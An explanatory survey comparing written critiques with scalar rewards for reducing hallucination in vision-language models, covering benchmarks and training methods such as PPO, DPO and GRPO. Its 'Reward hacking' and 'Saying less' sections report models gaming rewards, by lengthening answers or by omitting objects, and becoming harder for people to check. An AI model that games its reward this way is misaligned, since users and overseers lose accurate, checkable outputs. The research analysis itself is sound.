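# Natural-language critique versus scalar reward as training signals for reducing hallucination in vision-language models

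## What is being compared, and how hallucination is measured

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. Its description of a photograph is usually mostly right, but it may include details that the image doesn't support, such as a spoon that is not on the table, a wrong colour, or three dogs where there are two. Researchers call such text hallucination. Developers can train a model to hallucinate less by scoring its responses and using the score, a number called a scalar reward, as the training signal. They can also give the model a written critique that identifies the errors in a response.

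In *Volcano*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2023) trained a model to criticise and revise its own answers, and compared it with a model that had learned from a scalar reward. They concluded that natural-language feedback, which a model can interpret directly, works better than scalar feedback, partly because language carries more information than a number. That premise is hard to dispute, but it does not establish that a training method uses the extra information or that the model hallucinates less afterwards, so both need testing.

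### How an image becomes text

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, describe the usual design as a vision encoder, a language model, and a network that connects them. In Volcano, the encoder scales the image to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches, each with its own list of numbers. The connecting network turns these lists into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. In LLaVA-RLHF, the model that Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, this network is a single linear layer. The language model then processes the image much as it would a long run of extra words.

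It then writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*, set this out as a sequence of choices. At each step the model has the image, the prompt and the tokens so far, and it picks the next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ to image $I$ and prompt $x$ is the product of those choices:

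$$\pi(y \mid I, x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid I, x, y_{<t})$$

The distribution $\pi$ is the policy, and training changes it.

Every factor depends on both the image and the earlier words, but the formula doesn't fix how much each one counts. The language model also has strong expectations about which words go together, most of them learned from text alone. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives a clear example from an older generation of captioning models. A model described a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork. A classifier given only the image ranked bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table highest, while a language model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" first.

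Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in four vision-language models using MSCOCO, a large set of everyday photographs with labeled objects. On average, between 42% and 55% of the hallucinated objects in an image were among the ten most frequent objects in the dataset. This is a correlation, so there could be other causes, such as an encoder that loses fine detail.

### Kinds of hallucination

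The example throughout is an image of a silver pot full of red berries. It comes from a benchmark question about the pot's colour, which Volcano first answered "red". Suppose a model captions the image "A red pot full of berries on a table".

The red pot is an attribute hallucination, a wrong property of something that is in the image. Mentioning a spoon that the image does not show would be an object hallucination. "Two pots" would be a count hallucination, and "berries beside the pot" would be a relation hallucination, since the pot and berries are both present but positioned differently.

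Objects get most of the attention in the literature, partly because they are the easiest to check. In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), however, people corrected about 1,400 model responses by hand, and only 41.2% of the corrections concerned objects. Positions made up 20.3%, numbers 16.5% and attributes 10.0%, with smaller shares for actions and miscellaneous errors. Papers also define these categories differently. The AMBER benchmark, for instance, treats counts and actions as attributes, and its relation questions ask only whether two objects touch.

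### One judgement in four forms

Someone who compares the caption with the photograph can see that the pot is silver and that it is the berries that are red. How much of this information reaches the model depends on the form of the feedback.

| Form | Feedback on "A red pot full of berries on a table" |
|---|---|
| Written critique | "The pot is silver. The berries inside it are red. The table is correct." |
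| Token-level score | −1 on "red", 0 on every other word |
| Rating | 2 out of 5 |
| Preference label | Worse than "A silver pot full of berries on a table" |

The token-level score shows where the error is but not what the right colour would be, and the rating shows neither. The preference label is a single bit, but it comes with two full responses. In the table, these differ by one word, so comparing them reveals the correction. Two responses sampled independently from a model usually differ in many places, and the label does not identify which difference mattered. Sun and colleagues asked annotators which of two responses had fewer hallucinations and, in a tie, which was more helpful or less incorrect. Their reward model was trained on these choices without the reasons for them.

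Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of language feedback for AI agents in general, order training methods by how much of the verbal judgement survives:

1. Feedback-conditioned modelling keeps the whole critique. A training example is a triple of input, critique and revised output.
2. Self-improvement uses the judgement as a filter. The model trains on the responses that pass, so captions with a silver pot stay in the data and captions with a red one drop out.
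3. Process supervision keeps a score for each step and discards the wording. Scores on the sentences or tokens of a caption belong at about this level.
4. Preference shaping reduces a comparison of two responses to one scalar. A rating of a whole response is just as compressed.

This ordering reflects how much language each method retains, not how well it works. Tayal and colleagues say that theory cannot yet predict when verbal feedback improves the resulting policy or lets it learn from fewer examples. They also think the loss of detail in preference labels is increasingly justified because language models can produce the labels easily. If Lee and colleagues are right, though, methods nearer the top should reduce hallucination more, other things being equal, which they rarely are. Unlike a rating, a critique both locates and describes the error, so an experiment that replaces one with the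 other cannot show whether the location or the description helped.

### Changing an answer and changing the model

A critique can be given at test time or during training. Suppose a model describes a silver pot as red and a user corrects it. The model can use this test-time feedback to write a better caption, but its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same, so it may call the pot red again when shown the same photograph in a new conversation. Training-time feedback changes the weights, so its effect carries over to every later image, for better or worse. Tayal and colleagues treat this persistence as the main distinction in their survey, and they note that the same feedback can have quite different effects depending on when the model receives it.

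The distinction matters for the Volcano claim because Volcano trains on critiques and also writes one each time it answers. A lower hallucination rate could come from better weights, from the extra round of checking, or from both.

### Counting objects in captions

The oldest of the measures in common use is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. A program extracts the objects that a caption mentions, maps synonyms onto the 80 object types of COCO ("player" becomes "person"), and checks them against the image's object labels and against captions that people wrote for it. CHAIR has a version per object and a version per response:

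$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Here is a small invented test set of three captions.

| Caption | COCO objects mentioned | Of these, absent from the image |
|---|---|---|
| A red pot full of berries on a table, with a spoon | 2 | 1 (spoon) |
| A long description of a kitchen | 8 | 1 |
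| A dog asleep on a couch | 2 | 0 |

CHAIR per object is 2/12, or 16.7%, and CHAIR per response is 2/3, or 66.7%. The colour of the pot affects neither figure because CHAIR counts only objects. Pots and berries are also not among the 80 types.

Suppose the model shortens its first caption to "A red pot full of berries". CHAIR per object falls to 1/10 and CHAIR per response to 1/3. Removing the spoon is a real improvement, but the caption also omits the table and still calls the pot red. If the three photographs contain 1, 10 and 2 labelled objects, the captions now mention 9 of the 13 instead of 10, so coverage (the share of the image's content that a response correctly mentions) drops from 77% to 69%.

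Changing the prompt alone can shift both caption length and CHAIR scores. Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same images. The average caption grew from 64 to 91 words, and CHAIR per response rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. CHAIR figures are therefore comparable only under the same prompt and length limit. For this reason, the 2025 paper *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* reports CHAIR alongside recall, the share of labelled objects that the caption mentions.

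Object HalBench applies the same idea to detailed descriptions. Yu and colleagues' version uses 300 COCO images and eight prompts. ChatGPT extracts the objects, with instructions to leave out colours and materials, so a red pot would again go unrecorded. The denominator of the response-level rate includes only responses that mention at least one COCO object, so the shortened example gives 1/2 where CHAIR gives 1/3. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026) reports the rate with both denominators, along with the number of captions that mention any object, so readers can tell if captions have become vaguer. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) uses the name "Object HalBench" for a different test, with 500 images and a single prompt.

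Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, built coverage into the benchmark itself. People annotated 1,004 images, and the model receives the prompt "Describe this image." If $R$ is the set of annotatable objects in a response and $A$ the set of objects in the image, then

$$\text{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|R \cap A|}{|R|} \qquad \text{Cover} = \frac{|R \cap A|}{|A|}$$

Hal is the share of responses whose CHAIR is above zero. Cog, the fourth metric, is the share of mentioned objects that appear on a list of objects the annotators expected models to hallucinate. AMBER computes each score per response and then averages, while the original CHAIR pools the objects from all responses first, as *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) points out. On the first three captions above, averaging gives 20.8% and pooling gives 16.7%.

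Hal covers only objects. AMBER tests attributes and relations separately with yes/no questions, which could include "Is the pot red in this image?" Its first results show why Hal should be reported with Cover. Qwen-VL had a lower Hal than GPT-4V (23.6% against 30.7%), but it also mentioned fewer of the annotated objects (49.4% against 67.1%).

### Asking questions

POPE, by Li and colleagues, uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" instead of captions. The standard set has 500 images with six questions each, and half the questions are about objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the image. The last method, called "adversarial" sampling, is the hardest for models, as one would expect if they rely on learned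 associations between objects.

The usual scores are accuracy and F1, which combines precision (how often a "yes" is right) with recall (how many present objects get a "yes"). A model that always says yes has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7%. The early model MultiModal-GPT scored exactly this. Training against hallucination can create the opposite bias, where a model avoids affirming absent objects by answering "no" more often. This can be detected from recall and the share of "yes" answers. For POPE, these figures serve as the measure of coverage, though they cannot show how much the model would mention unprompted. Li and colleagues found that objects a model denied almost never appeared in its captions. Sun and colleagues reported that yes/no answers sometimes disagree with a model's detailed descriptions, and they wrote a benchmark of open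 questions instead.

MMHal-Bench measures hallucination with 96 questions of eight types, including questions about attributes, counting, spatial relations and objects that are not in the image. Sun and colleagues chose questions on which an early LLaVA model hallucinated. GPT-4 grades each response without access to the image, using a list of the image's object categories and a human-written answer. A response that scores below 3 counts as hallucinated.

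MMHal-Bench can register a red pot, which most of the object counts cannot, but it is imprecise. With 96 questions, one answer moves the hallucination rate by about one percentage point, and a rate near 50% has a standard error of about five points. Reports also conflict on how reliable its grader, GPT-4, is. Sun and colleagues found that it agreed with human judgements in 94% of cases on two models. Yu and colleagues found it unreliable because the annotations it is given are incomplete, and used people to measure the rate instead. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive answers can score high, and they recommend running a general helpfulness benchmark alongside.

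### Why a low rate is not enough

The easiest way for a model to avoid hallucination is to say nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about language models in general, noting that one that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. The paper mainly criticizes ordinary benchmarks, which reward guessing because they give no credit for admitting uncertainty. A caption benchmark that counts only false objects has the opposite bias, since a model can improve its score by mentioning fewer objects.

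*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri et al., 2026) tested six mitigation methods on three models to measure how often reducing hallucination also reduces recall. On LLaVA-NeXT, CHAIR per response was positively correlated with object recall (0.73), as was AMBER's Hal with Cover (0.70). Two of the six methods lowered CHAIR without losing recall, so the trade-off is not inevitable. All six adjust the model during generation without changing its weights. The same trade-off may occur in models trained to hallucinate less, but the study did not test this.

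Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on long descriptions written by GPT-4V, and it then mentioned far more objects. But the share of responses in which human annotators found a hallucinated object also rose, from 21.9% to 45.2%.

Lower coverage is not always worse for the user. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study in which visually impaired people differed on whether they wanted captions to be complete or correct, and many put correctness first. But a hallucination rate alone cannot distinguish a model that has learned to correctly describe a pot as silver from one that has stopped mentioning the pot.

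## Training on one number per response

A rating of 2 out of 5 for "A red pot full of berries on a table" can be used to train a model even though it contains no information about the pot, because training only requires a signal for which captions to make more likely and which to make less likely. The three main methods are PPO (proximal policy optimization), DPO (direct preference optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization). PPO trains the policy on scores from a separate reward model. DPO trains on preference pairs without a reward model. GRPO samples several responses to the same image and scores them relative to one another.

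### A reward model and PPO

LLaVA-RLHF, from 2023, was the first vision-language model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sun and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from a model they had fine-tuned on example answers, then paid crowdworkers about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons.

They then trained a reward model to predict the workers' choices. It has the same design as the vision-language model, except that a final layer turns the last token's vector into a single number, $r$. For an image $I$, a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

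$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(I,x,y_w) - r(I,x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a difference in scores into a probability. If the reward model gives the silver-pot caption 1.0 and the red-pot caption 0.0, it assigns a probability of 73% to the human's choice. Only the difference enters the loss, so the scores have no absolute meaning.

Next, the policy $\pi_\theta$ writes responses to new prompts. These sampled responses are called rollouts. The reward model scores each one, and training maximizes

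$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(I,x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting model, $\pi_{\text{init}}$, and $\beta$ (0.1 in LLaVA-RLHF) sets the weight of the KL penalty. The penalty limits this movement because the reward model was trained on the starting model's answers and may score very different text inaccurately.

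PPO is the algorithm that climbs this objective. It needs an advantage $A_t$ for each token, meaning how much better the rollout turned out than expected at that point, and a third network, the value model, supplies the expectation. If $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the rollout was sampled, PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

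A positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. The clip removes the incentive to change that probability by more than a fraction $\epsilon$ based on one batch, which limits the damage from noisy scores.

In early runs, Sun and colleagues found that the reward model sometimes missed the policy's hallucinations. They had initialized it from the same kind of fine-tuned model as the policy, so it had similar weaknesses in vision. To fix this, they developed Factually Augmented RLHF, which adds text about the image to the reward model's input: five human-written captions for COCO images, or written rationales for questions from the A-OKVQA dataset. If a caption mentions a silver pot, the reward model can use it to recognize "a red pot" as an error. The policy never sees this text and still receives only a number. They also added a bonus for correct answers to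 questions with a known answer, and a length penalty that takes 20 points from a detailed description using half of the 896-token limit.

| LLaVA-RLHF | MMHal-Bench score (0 to 6) | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, before RLHF | 1.76 | 67% |
| 7B, after RLHF | 2.05 | 68% |
| 13B, before RLHF | 2.43 | 55% |
| 13B, after RLHF | 2.53 | 57% |

The scores rose, but the hallucination rate did not fall for either the 7B or the 13B model (7 and 13 billion parameters). Changes of one or two points are well within the noise of a 96-question benchmark, so they are best read as no measurable effect on the rate. Better supervised data had already lowered the 7B model's hallucination rate from 76% to 67%. RLHF did improve general helpfulness, raising the 7B model's score from 86.3 to 94.1 on LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to open questions.

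### Preference pairs without a reward model

DPO rests on a piece of algebra. The policy that maximizes $J$ gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the image and the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, so the reward-model loss becomes a loss on the policy itself. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, write it for images as

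$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid I,x)}\right)$$

At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the silver-pot caption and halves that of the red-pot caption. With $\beta = 0.1$, the term in brackets becomes $0.1 \times (\log 2 + \log 2) = 0.139$, and the loss falls to 0.626. DPO doesn't score rollouts during training or fit a value model, so it needs much less compute than PPO and is usually more stable.

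The DPO loss includes the image, but a model can lower the loss without using it. Wang and colleagues trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the run with every image removed. The two versions scored about the same on MMHal-Bench. Apparently much of what the model learned from these pairs was which wording people or models prefer, which it can learn from text alone.

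One remedy is to build pairs in which the preferred and rejected responses are similar in style. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this by sampling all the candidate responses from the same model with the same prompt, changing only the random seed. When they replaced the preferred responses with human-written ones, the training data became more accurate but the trained model got worse. Its response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 25.7%, compared with 10.1% when the preferred responses were the model's own samples. They suspect that the model learned superficial patterns in the human-written text.

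To rank the candidates, RLAIF-V splits each response into separate claims and turns each claim into a yes/no question, such as "Is the pot red?" An open-weight model, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no". The response's score is minus the number of claims for which "no" is more likely. The red-pot caption might score −1 and the silver-pot caption 0, so the silver-pot caption is preferred. This procedure identifies the wrong claim, but DPO receives only the two captions and a label for which one is preferred.

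Four rounds of this, with fresh samples each time, cut LLaVA-1.5 7B's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 54.5% to 10.5%. The share of responses in which human judges found any hallucination fell less, from 67.1% to 44.5%. Yu and colleagues also asked the same labeler for one overall quality rating per response. People agreed with only 66.7% of the resulting pairs, against 96.7% for the claim-by-claim method, and the trained models had hallucination rates of 53.1% and 20.6%, respectively. Both sets of pairs had the same form, so the difference came from the quality of the judgements. An experiment that compares critiques with preference labels therefore has to hold that quality fixed, or it may measure differences in labeling quality instead of the effect of the feedback's form.

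Wang and colleagues changed the objective instead. Their method, mDPO, adds a second comparison in which the response stays the same and the image changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I',x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I',x)}\right)$$

Here $I'$ is a random crop of less than 20% of the original image. The text is identical on both sides, so the policy can reduce this loss only by making the response depend more on the image. A crop worked better than an unrelated image, which is too easy to tell apart from the original.

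DPO trains a policy to widen the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected responses. The gap can widen even when both become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. Wang and colleagues saw the preferred response lose probability this way, so they added a third term, the anchor $-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I,x)} - \delta\big)$ with $\delta = 0$, which pushes the preferred response's probability above the starting model's.

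On Bunny, ordinary DPO barely changed the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench (43.0% before, 44.3% after), while mDPO lowered it to 27.0%. Without the image comparison the rate was 40.3%, and without the anchor it was 34.3%, so the image comparison contributed more to the reduction. The largest gain on MMHal-Bench was on questions about things that are not in the picture, where the average score rose from 0.83 to 4.17 out of 6. On attribute questions, such as whether a pot is red, the average fell from 3.92 to 3.08. That drop may be noise, since there are only twelve questions of each type, but the scores show no sign of improvement.

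### Scoring a group of captions

GRPO dispenses with the value model. For each image and prompt, the policy samples a group of $N$ responses and a reward function scores them. As Nguyen and colleagues set out in their survey of these methods, the advantage of response $i$ is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

The policy then maximizes

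$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid I,x)}\,A_i - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the samples. In practice, implementations usually clip the ratio as PPO does.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a caption with no false statement and 0 otherwise, and the policy samples these four captions of the berry photograph, which shows no spoon.

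| Caption | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| A silver pot full of red berries on a table | 1 | +1 |
| A silver pot on a table | 1 | +1 |
| A red pot full of berries on a table | 0 | −1 |
| A silver pot full of red berries on a table, with a spoon | 0 | −1 |

The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A caption's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its single advantage applies to every token. In the last caption, "silver", "red berries" and "table" are correct but receive the same −1 as the incorrect "spoon".

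Adding up the advantages at each choice of word shows what the first update does. After "A", three captions continue with "silver", for a total of +1, and one continues with "red", for −1, so the policy learns the right colour. After "A silver pot", two captions continue with "full of red berries", one rewarded and one penalized, so their advantages cancel. The third leaves out the berries and contributes +1. This group therefore makes the policy less inclined to mention the berries, even though both silver-pot captions that mentioned them described them correctly.

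This is a failure of credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a response earned the reward. More samples help if the spoon was a chance error, because most captions that mention the berries will then earn a 1 and the phrase will score higher on average. But when the reward requires a caption with no errors, averaging can't remove the incentive to mention less, because every additional statement is another chance to fail. If each statement is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a caption with two statements earns the reward 81% of the time and one with ten earns it 35% of the time.

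PPO and DPO both have difficulty singling out the false words in a response. LLaVA-RLHF's PPO settings pass the whole final reward back to every token. PPO then subtracts the value model's estimate of the expected reward at each token, which makes the updates less noisy but doesn't identify the false word. The DPO loss lowers the log-probability of every token in the rejected response with equal weight. If the preferred and rejected responses begin with the same words, the terms for those words cancel, but this helps only when the two responses are nearly the same. Rewarding individual sentences, claims or tokens addresses the problem more directly.

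If every response in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups and keeps sampling until it has enough groups with mixed rewards.

### Reward hacking

A policy can raise its score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Sun and colleagues saw it in their runs without the extra captions. The policy learned to write longer answers, which the reward model scored higher, and the 7B model's LLaVA-Bench score rose from 86.3 to 93.4 while its MMHal-Bench score stayed at 1.8. The factually augmented version reached 2.1 on MMHal-Bench, but it also included the bonus for known answers, so the captions may not account for the whole gain.

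*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) similarly reports that models that reached a higher reward during reinforcement learning did worse on benchmarks than models held closer to their starting point by a larger $\beta$. A rising reward is therefore weak evidence that hallucination is falling.

Replacing the learned reward model with a check against a reference answer closes off some of these routes, but training can still make the remaining hallucinations harder for people to detect. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, trained LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B with DAPO on questions about images, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy rose from 60.7% to 77.3%. They then showed ten people 100 hallucinated sentences from the model's image descriptions before training and 100 from after, alongside the images. People caught 70% of the earlier hallucinations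 and 60% of the later ones.

Training may have removed obvious errors faster than subtle ones without teaching the policy to deceive, and with a sample of 100 sentences, chance could also have played a part. Either way, users see fewer errors but have more trouble noticing those that remain. Pang and colleagues also tried a larger penalty for wrong answers to questions that people had found hard to check. Accuracy reached 79.0%, and people caught 77.2% of the remaining hallucinations. This signal was still one number per response, so the earlier loss of detectability came from what the reward measured, not from its being a single number.

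### Saying less

*Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) measures the other main failure most clearly. The paper uses PPO to train InstructBLIP, a 2023 model, directly on automatic caption metrics, and computes the reward from COCO's object labels once each caption is complete. Training adjusts only a 20-token learned prompt and a small value layer, while the model's own weights stay frozen.

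Their first reward was one minus the per-object CHAIR score, which is the precision of the objects mentioned. The second, the Object Consistency Score, is the F1 of precision and recall:

$$\text{OCS} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For a kitchen photograph with 10 labeled objects, a caption that names 7 of them and one absent object has a precision of 0.875 and a recall of 0.7. A caption that names only the sink has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. The CHAIR reward is higher for the sink caption (1 versus 0.875), while OCS is higher for the longer caption (0.78 versus 0.18).

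The policy trained with the CHAIR reward exploited the loophole. The share of captions containing a hallucinated object fell from 60.9% to 14.4%, but recall fell from 71.3% to 20.6%. With OCS, the hallucination rate was 17.8% and recall was 70.2%. These results come from single training runs, but the random seed is unlikely to explain a 50-point gap in recall.

Training can reduce coverage even when the reward isn't based directly on CHAIR. After RLHF, the 7B LLaVA-RLHF model answered "yes" to 41.8% of POPE questions, down from 47.1%. The table below gives recall for the questions whose absent objects were chosen at random, calculated from the published accuracy and "yes" rates.

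| Study | Training | Hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | PPO, LLaVA-RLHF 7B | Absent objects affirmed: 8% → 5% | POPE recall: 81% → 74% |
| Wang and colleagues | mDPO, Bunny 3B | AMBER Hal: 64.9% → 37.7% | AMBER Cover: 75.6% → 67.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | mDPO, LLaVA-1.5 7B | AMBER Hal: 34.7% → 24.5% | AMBER Cover: 51.8% → 52.4% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | PPO with CHAIR reward, InstructBLIP | CHAIR per response: 60.9% → 14.4% | Object recall: 71.3% → 20.6% |
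| Nguyen and colleagues | PPO with OCS reward, InstructBLIP | CHAIR per response: 60.9% → 17.8% | Object recall: 71.3% → 70.2% |

Training with the mDPO objective lowered Bunny's coverage by eight points but did not lower LLaVA-1.5's, so the drop in coverage depends on the model as well as the method. Bunny started with far higher coverage and far more hallucination than LLaVA-1.5.

As with CHAIR, a response can do well on RLAIF-V's score by making no claims, because it then has no rejected claims. Yu and colleagues guarded against this by filtering the pairs until preferred and rejected responses differed by less than a word in average length. They also found that the reward implied by a DPO-trained model favours short responses. When they used it to pick the best of 64 answers, the chosen answers were 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples. When they divided the reward by the number of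 tokens, the chosen answers were 3.9 words longer. Their main results include no Cover score because they use AMBER's yes/no questions instead of its captioning task.

A response-level reward can also increase coverage if coverage is part of the score. In *VCap*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL-8B, a much stronger model than InstructBLIP. A judge model receives the image, the policy's caption and a reference caption from another model. It lists facts that the policy left out or got wrong, checks each against the image, and gives scores from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and text quality. The reward is a weighted combination of the three scores. The judge's list amounts to a short written critique, but training uses only the scores.

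Two rounds of training raised factuality on the CapMAS captioning benchmark from 76.3 to 86.4 and coverage from 71.3 to 74.2. The second round used references written by the first-round model. Ablations on the first round show that the policy closely follows the reward. Removing the completeness score lowered recall on a second benchmark, DecapBench, from 58.8 to 55.3, just below the untrained model's 55.6. CapMAS factuality returned to its starting level without the correctness score.

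Human annotators confirmed 494 errors and 4,137 omissions in VCap's captions of 500 images, against 996 and 7,997 for GPT-5.4. VCap's captions averaged about 1,500 words and GPT-5.4's about 370, which partly explains why VCap had fewer omissions but not why it had fewer errors. The reward agreed with people about which of two models' captions was better only 61% of the time, with ties counted as agreement.

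The benefit depended on how training used the score. When Lu and colleagues used the same reward to pick the best of eight captions from the untrained model and fine-tuned on the winners, factuality rose by less than a point and coverage fell by 0.2. Sun and colleagues had found a similar result in 2023, when filtering the training data with their reward model left MMHal-Bench scores largely unchanged. One explanation they offer is that a model trained only to imitate good answers never receives a negative signal about its own hallucinations.

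## Training on scores and corrections tied to parts of a response

When a response mentions a spoon that isn't in the image, a penalty on the whole response also penalizes the correct words. One remedy is to attach the judgement to the part of the text it concerns. A person or a judge model marks the false words, corrects them, or lists the false claims, often with a reason for each. Training then converts these annotations into scores, weights or preference pairs, so the reasons never reach the policy. These methods matter for the Volcano claim because they use the location of the error, which a critique contains and a rating lacks, but discard most of the critique's wording.

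### Marking errors and correcting them

In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) introduced M-HalDetect, an early dataset of this kind. Ten annotators reviewed 16,000 InstructBLIP descriptions of 4,000 COCO images and marked each stretch of text as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis", meaning subjective comment such as praise for a scenic street.

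Their training method, fine-grained DPO, works on these spans directly and needs no preference pairs. For a span $y$, let $x$ be the image, the prompt and all the text before the span, and let $r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(\beta r) & \text{if the span is accurate} \\ -\log \sigma(-\beta r) & \text{if it is inaccurate} \end{cases}$$

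An annotator might mark "A red pot" as inaccurate in the response "A red pot full of berries on a table" and mark the rest as accurate. Training then lowers the probability of the words marked inaccurate and raises the probability of the rest.

In human evaluation on 50 new images, the inaccurate share of the descriptive text fell from 29% to 17%. A version that also penalized analysis did no better than the original model, at 30%. InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect that suppressing this sentence made the model keep writing after it ran out of accurate things to describe. If so, a penalty on one sentence can change the rest of the response. They also noticed that descriptions had become slightly more generic, which their hallucination measure does not capture.

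A label that marks "a red pot" as wrong doesn't supply the right colour. Training on it lowers the probability of "red", but can shift that probability to another wrong colour as easily as to the right one. Yu and colleagues raised this objection to M-HalDetect, and for RLHF-V they had annotators write corrections instead. The annotators changed only the false segments, an average of 2.65 per 64-word response. The original and corrected responses form a preference pair that differs only where a person found an error.

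Their variant of DPO also gives the corrected segments more weight. It replaces the log-probability of a response with

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{unchanged}} \log p(y_i) + \gamma \sum_{\text{corrected}} \log p(y_i)\Big], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|$$

where $|y_u|$ and $|y_c|$ count the unchanged and corrected tokens and $\gamma = 5$. If "red" becomes "silver" in our nine-word caption, and each word is one token, the changed word gets 5/13 of the total weight, or 38%, instead of 1/9, or 11%.

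The weighting mattered much less than the corrected pairs. People found a hallucination in 74.7% of the original model's responses to 146 prompts. Fine-tuning on human-written answers to visual questions lowered this to 65.1%, ordinary DPO on the corrected pairs lowered it to 57.5%, and adding the extra weight lowered it to 55.5%. The difference between the last two figures is only three responses, and errors in numbers rose from 11.6% to 14.4% of responses with the weighting.

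Yu and colleagues also found that 200 corrections reduced hallucination about as much as roughly 2,000 of the ranked pairs from LLaVA-RLHF. The form of the feedback may not explain the whole difference, because the corrections applied to the trained model's own responses, while the ranked pairs came from a different model.

Two systems from 2024 replaced most of the human labelling. In FGAIF, Jing and Du used AI feedback to train separate reward models for object, attribute and relation errors, then ran PPO with a reward for each segment. TLDR is a reward model that scores every token. Its developers introduced errors into correct captions, so they knew which tokens were wrong without asking annotators. For the berry caption, an ideal TLDR model would penalize only the word "red".

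### Turning a written critique into a preference pair

A critique can both locate a hallucination and correct it. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, used written critiques to produce preference pairs without human annotators. They call their training method hallucination severity-aware DPO (HSA-DPO).

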